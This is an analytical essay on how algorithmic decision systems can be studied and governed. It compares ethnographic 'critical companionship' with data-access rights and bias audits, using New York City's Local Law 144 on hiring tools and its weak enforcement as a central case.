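In *Critical companionship*, Ziewitz and Singh (2021) set out to study data subjects, their term for people whom a system records, scores or classifies. Researchers can watch people use most media technologies, but credit scoring, risk assessment and predictive policing track people without their active participation and operate in the background long before they come to matter. Unlike an SEO consultant, who thinks about rankings all day and can talk about them at length, someone with a credit score may not think about it for years.

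Ziewitz and Singh name three difficulties for research. The first is limited awareness, because a researcher cannot easily recruit people to study something they haven't noticed. The second is embeddedness. The woman whose bank refused her a car loan would probably describe her trouble as needing a car to get to work, and her score would come up partway through a story about money, family and employers. The third is ongoing inquiry. She is still trying to find out what happened, so what she tells a researcher in March may differ from what she believes in June.

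Their answer is critical companionship, a method they adapted from nursing research. The researcher accompanies a person over time and pays critical attention to how each influences what the other is trying to find out. For the study of credit repair, Ziewitz and his colleagues followed low-income participants for a year through diaries and interviews. A single interview would have covered only one stage of each person's search, and would probably have missed the confusion that came before or the change of mind that followed.

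A companion also changes what participants do. If a researcher asks the woman whether she has looked at her credit file, she may go home and request it, then write her next diary entry about it. An experimenter would call this contamination. Ziewitz and Singh openly treat it as part of what they are studying, but this leaves no way to know what she would have understood if nobody had asked. The method also demands a lot of the participants, who have to keep a diary about a problem that may already be taking up too much of their time.

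In a conversation about data ethnography that Burkhardt, van Geenen and colleagues published in *Interrogating Datafication* (2022), Ziewitz reported finding that the details of credit scoring algorithms were "not the first thing on people's minds". He admits that this may sound trivial but thinks it has large consequences, because efforts to make credit scoring more transparent may help less than their supporters claim.

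The finding supports a narrower conclusion, which is that people who are behind on their rent have little use for a list of variables and weights, and a reformer who offers them one has misjudged what they need. But people don't always think about what determines their situation. Hardly any hospital patient thinks about the ventilation system, for example, even though it may be spreading the infection. The year of diaries can show how people experience a broken score and what they try to do about it, but somebody would have to examine the formula to determine whether it treats them fairly.

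Experience is also complicated evidence, as Ziewitz and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2024 editorial. Lee and colleagues cite the historian Joan Scott's warning that what counts as experience is always contested. They mention the folk tale that Facebook listens to its users' conversations and then shows them related advertisements. Researchers can learn from such stories how people make sense of a system they can't see into, but shouldn't mistake the stories for a description of how it works.

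The Digital Due Process Clinic at Cornell applies the same approach in practice, with teams of undergraduates from different disciplines. The clinic avoids the problem of limited awareness because it works on behalf of people who already feel mistreated. For the same reason, its cases can't show how often automated decisions go wrong. They also leave out people who never found out that a system had scored them, and who may be worse off.

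### From single cases to large models

"Ethnography does not scale well," Ziewitz says in the conversation that Burkhardt and colleagues published. He sees little point in trying to fix this with larger teams or self-reporting apps, and recommends an "ethnography of ones". In his research on online reviews of British hospitals, for example, he followed particular postings from the patients who wrote them, through the site's moderation process, to the hospital wards and offices where they ended up. The scale of the system gave frontline staff and patients little trouble and was a problem mainly for the people who had to turn the postings into data.

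Tommaso Venturini, another participant in the conversation, pressed him on this. Classic ethnographers could count on the action taking place in one well-defined situation, and Venturini asked what happens to situated research when the action is spread across continents and languages. Ziewitz said he didn't think he had an answer, and suggested asking where the preoccupation with scale came from. He suspects that researchers have borrowed it, along with words like "platform", from the companies they study. Even if he is right, that doesn't help someone who needs to know how a scoring system treats a million people. Following one posting carefully can reveal a step that nobody had noticed, but it can't show how often that step goes wrong.

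Large learned models are harder to study than the Oxford walk, where an observer could write down how people made the rules, argued about them and changed them. Nobody writes the rules inside a large language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. An AI agent told to take the next left also has to decide whether an alley counts as a street, but it may do so without any discussion that an ethnographer could overhear. To learn how it usually decides, researchers would have to test it on many alleys and compare the results, or study the weights directly. For these models, the walk mainly shows that even the plainest instruction needs some interpretation.

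Schinkel writes in a review of the field that anthropologists who go looking for algorithms "return empty-handed". That would not surprise Ziewitz, but with a learned model there is certainly something to find, because its developer can copy the weights, test them and switch the model off. An ethnographer who studies a company without finding the model may have been watching the wrong thing to find it.

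Fieldwork can still find effects that tests of a model would miss. Lee and colleagues discuss a study by Justesen and Plesner of a public debt collection agency whose predictive algorithm classified citizens by their "readiness to pay". Employees added their own categories, such as willing to pay, difficult and angry. The agency then also had to sort its employees to match them to the types of citizen the algorithm proposed. Measuring the accuracy of the predictions would not have revealed that staff had begun to treat some citizens as angry.

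## Comparison with transparency and audits

Governments that want some control over automated decisions have mostly relied on transparency and audits. Transparency requires a company to disclose or explain how its system works. In an audit, somebody tests the system's behaviour, or examines the people who run it, against a standard. Ziewitz listed both among the remedies people propose in the second act of the algorithmic drama, but he did not examine how well either works.

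The comparison below is not Ziewitz's own. The last column is an inference from his 2016 essay and his fieldwork.

| | Transparency | Audits | Ziewitz's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object of governance? | A company's use of data to judge people | A defined tool and its results | A situation in which people treat something as "the algorithm" |
| What counts as knowing it? | Seeing the data and an explanation of the decision | Measuring results against a standard | Watching what people do with the system and say about it |
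| Who must answer? | The company that holds the data | Whoever the law names, often the company that uses the tool | Nobody in advance, since the researcher has to find out who decides what |
| What can an affected person do? | Request the file, correct it, challenge the decision | Read the results, complain to a regulator | Work out what happened and look for a remedy, inside the law or outside it |

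Take the woman whose bank refused her a car loan because a lender wrongly reported a payment as late. If she can see her file, she can find the mistake. An audit of the bank's lending would probably miss it, because one wrong entry hardly changes the average for any group. An ethnographer might understand her situation better than anyone else, but couldn't make the bank do anything.

### The case for disclosure

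The legal scholar Frank Pasquale has argued for disclosure since at least his talk at the 2013 conference. In *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025), he distinguishes the right to data access, which lets people inspect and copy what a company holds about them, from the right to explainability, which lets them demand meaningful information about how the company used it.

Pasquale imagines a lender that trains a model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 past borrowers, including their groceries, playlists and arrest records. An applicant called Alice appears to have visited the New York Times website fifty times in one day. The lender deletes this figure, assuming her browser kept reloading the page. That guess helps shape her loan application. Nobody could discover it by reading the formula, but Alice might by comparing her file before and after the lender cleaned it. At its best, the transparency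 approach therefore covers much of what lies outside the algorithm in the computer scientist's sense, which weakens the complaint that its supporters are looking for a single hidden object.

It also helps with a problem from Ziewitz's research on credit repair, whose participants rarely thought about the details of scoring. A person doesn't have to study her own file if somebody else can do it for her, though somebody must first suspect that there is a file worth requesting. Pasquale reports that unions, journalists and civil society groups use access requests to expose bad practices, and that gig workers have rallied around the right to their data.

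The rights have gaps. According to Pasquale, the main American law on credit reports does not require disclosure of the data behind many types of algorithmic lending, and at least one European credit bureau has invoked trade secrecy against the EU's data protection rules. Businesses object to the cost of documenting and explaining their decisions. Pasquale replies that economic assessments tend to count these costs carefully but the benefits only occasionally.

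Companies can also obstruct disclosure to researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) compared the law with the policies of 19 designated services and looked more closely at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta. None of the four met every requirement Burnat and Davidson checked. X charged up to $5,000 a month for data that academics had once received free, while all four gave commercial partners extensive access. Burnat and Davidson mainly scored published policies, using a scale they devised, and their evidence stops at the end of 2024, so it offers little insight into how researchers fare now.

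One of Burnat and Davidson's examples suggests a limit of data access even where companies grant it. The public learned from internal Facebook research, leaked by a whistleblower, that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Burnat and Davidson blame the lack of outside access for how long this took to come out, and better access might well have helped. But the most damaging evidence was that people at the company already knew, and a researcher would not have found that in a feed of posts.

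### What a test adds, and what it leaves out

An auditor doesn't have to settle what an algorithm is. If a hiring tool advances half of the men who apply and a quarter of equally qualified women, the women are worse off whether the tool is a neural network or a checklist. Ziewitz's doubts about the algorithm as an object don't change this result. An audit can also cover thousands of applicants, while an ethnographer might follow a dozen.

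But someone has to decide what the right result would have been. Daniel Neyland's study of a surveillance project, which he presented at the 2013 conference and published in Ziewitz's special issue, shows people making such decisions. The project team wanted software that would watch airport cameras for events such as abandoned luggage, show operators only the relevant footage and have the rest deleted. They hoped this would make surveillance more ethical, because staff would see less of what passengers did.

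The team had to define abandonment as something the software could detect, such as a luggage-shaped object that stays a certain distance from any person-shaped object for a certain time. An auditor could count how often the software raised a false alarm, but whether an alarm is false can depend on the distance and time the team chose, as when a father leaves his suitcase by a pillar to chase a toddler. Neyland could ask the team about such choices while they could still change them.

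Neyland used "account-able", with a hyphen, to mean, as Garfinkel did, that people make what they do observable and reportable to one another as they do it. This is weaker than the accountability a regulator wants. Engineers can explain their choices to a resident ethicist every week without having to answer to the passengers. Neyland also studied only one project, from the inside and with its members' consent.

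A legislator can't simply require companies to observe themselves in this way. The law has to specify which tools it covers and who must act, so that companies can tell whether they are breaking it.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

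The law applies to software that does more than assist a human decision in a minor way. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to three cases:

- the employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simple output and considers nothing else
- the employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors

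A computer must also have picked at least some of the inputs and weights. If recruiters set every weight by hand, the tool falls outside the law, even if software adds up the points.

The auditor's main task is a short calculation of each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In one of the city's examples, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

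American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, following a rule of thumb in federal discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this figure would have complied with the audit requirement and could keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited it. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether a "culture fit" score predicts anything about the job.

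The law's reach depends heavily on how employers apply its definition to themselves. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that two employers using the same model can have different duties because one gives its score more weight. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, writes that they can properly regard themselves as outside the law if human managers play the predominant role. So whether the same software counts as an automated employment decision tool depends on how a company describes its recruiters' habits. This illustrates what Ziewitz means by enactment, though he published the idea five years before the city passed the law.

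For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students looked for the required documents in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

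An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring its duty, so the low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. The study's term for this ambiguity is "null compliance". The students could also have missed documents, because they never applied for the jobs and would not have received notices sent by email. Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 44 reports in all, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

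The published impact ratios are mostly good, but this may mainly reflect which employers were willing to publish. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, however, said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

### How the city enforced it

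The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to Hoodline (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received just two complaints about hiring tools in that time. One reason may be that complaints didn't reach the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never got there. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that a hotline worker told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

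A rejected applicant also couldn't have complained under the city's law that the tool misjudged her. On its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites reports of a missing audit, summary or notice. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide that process.

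The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had published audits, so the comparison shows how poorly the department checked such companies but provides no information about employers without a published audit.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this assurance is hard to trust because the department had hardly looked for violations.

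This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. But WilmerHale's main examples concern prices and subscriptions.

The law had some effect even when nobody enforced it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using such tools. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the tools, and no law requires an audit of recruiters who screen CVs themselves, however tired or overloaded they are.

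The record counts against Local Law 144 more than against audits in general. The city let employers judge for themselves whether they were covered, set no minimum score, kept no central register and waited for complaints. A stricter law could avoid all four weaknesses. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would close the gap in coverage and let applicants sue employers, vendors and developers. A stricter law would still need to specify what an auditor must examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 leaves open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

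### Judging the whole decision

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues for studying the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", which includes the organisation that makes the decisions, its staff, its software and the people it judges.

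In one of his examples, Kentucky judges began to receive risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the score was no more biased than the judges had been. The disparity arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban counties. Within a single county, release rates rose by similar amounts for white and Black defendants. An auditor who examined only the scores would have missed this cause.

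Narayanan also thinks that bias audits distract from whether hiring tools work at all. Journalists in Bavaria tested a product that assesses applicants from video, and its scores rose sharply when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Such a tool may treat every group equally and still be useless for all of them. But the journalists found the problem by testing outputs, which is a point in favour of audits, provided they test whether the tool works.

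Narayanan and Ziewitz both turn from the algorithm to the people and practices around it, but for different purposes. Narayanan wants to redesign the organisation, and is willing to measure it and weigh benefits against drawbacks to do so. He wants people to be able to get an explanation and to appeal, and admits that companies resist this because it requires staff, which cancels part of the saving from automation. An appeal could help the woman at the bank. Ziewitz's essay proposes nothing comparable, although his clinic at Cornell helps people look for remedies.

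In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI allowed a version of this wider examination by having outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could examine the organisation as well as its models. Someone who tests only a finished model can learn what it does in the test, but not who can delay its release or how the company handled an engineer's warning. The evaluators' position is somewhat like Neyland's on the surveillance project, and it has the same weakness, because the organisation being examined decides whom to let in.

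### Whether a regulator can use Ziewitz's approach

The obvious objection to Ziewitz's approach is that it gives regulators no rule to apply. An inspector who wants to fine a company needs what Blumer called a definitive concept, one that makes clear whether a tool is covered, and Ziewitz deliberately offered only a sensitizing concept.

An open concept suits a researcher, but the lack of a definition can do harm because it also suits organisations that do not want to report anything. Smart Cities Dive reports that the State Comptroller's follow-up audit of New York City's own use of AI found that the city still had no agreed definition of AI and that its agencies were not clearly reporting their use of AI tools.

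A defender of Ziewitz could reply that his approach belongs at an earlier stage, when legislators are choosing what to regulate. Suppose a researcher had spent a month with recruiters before the city wrote its rule. One recruiter receives 900 applications, has software rank them, and reads the top thirty carefully. She sincerely says that she makes every decision herself and that the ranking is only a convenience, and her company concludes that the law doesn't apply. Yet 870 people have lost their chance because of the ranking. A legislator who had heard about her might have written the rule to cover any tool that determines whose application a person reads, regardless of how much weight the recruiter gives it.

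This reply seems right but limited, and the recruiter is invented. Students found actual faults of Local Law 144 by searching websites, auditors by making test calls, and lawyers by reading the definition closely. None of them needed a theory of how people invoke algorithms. Fieldwork would have to reveal something that these simpler methods miss, early enough for a legislator to use it.

Legislators can also sometimes avoid defining the algorithm. The woman's right to dispute an error in her credit file is the same whether the bank uses a formula, a loan officer or an AI agent to assess the file.
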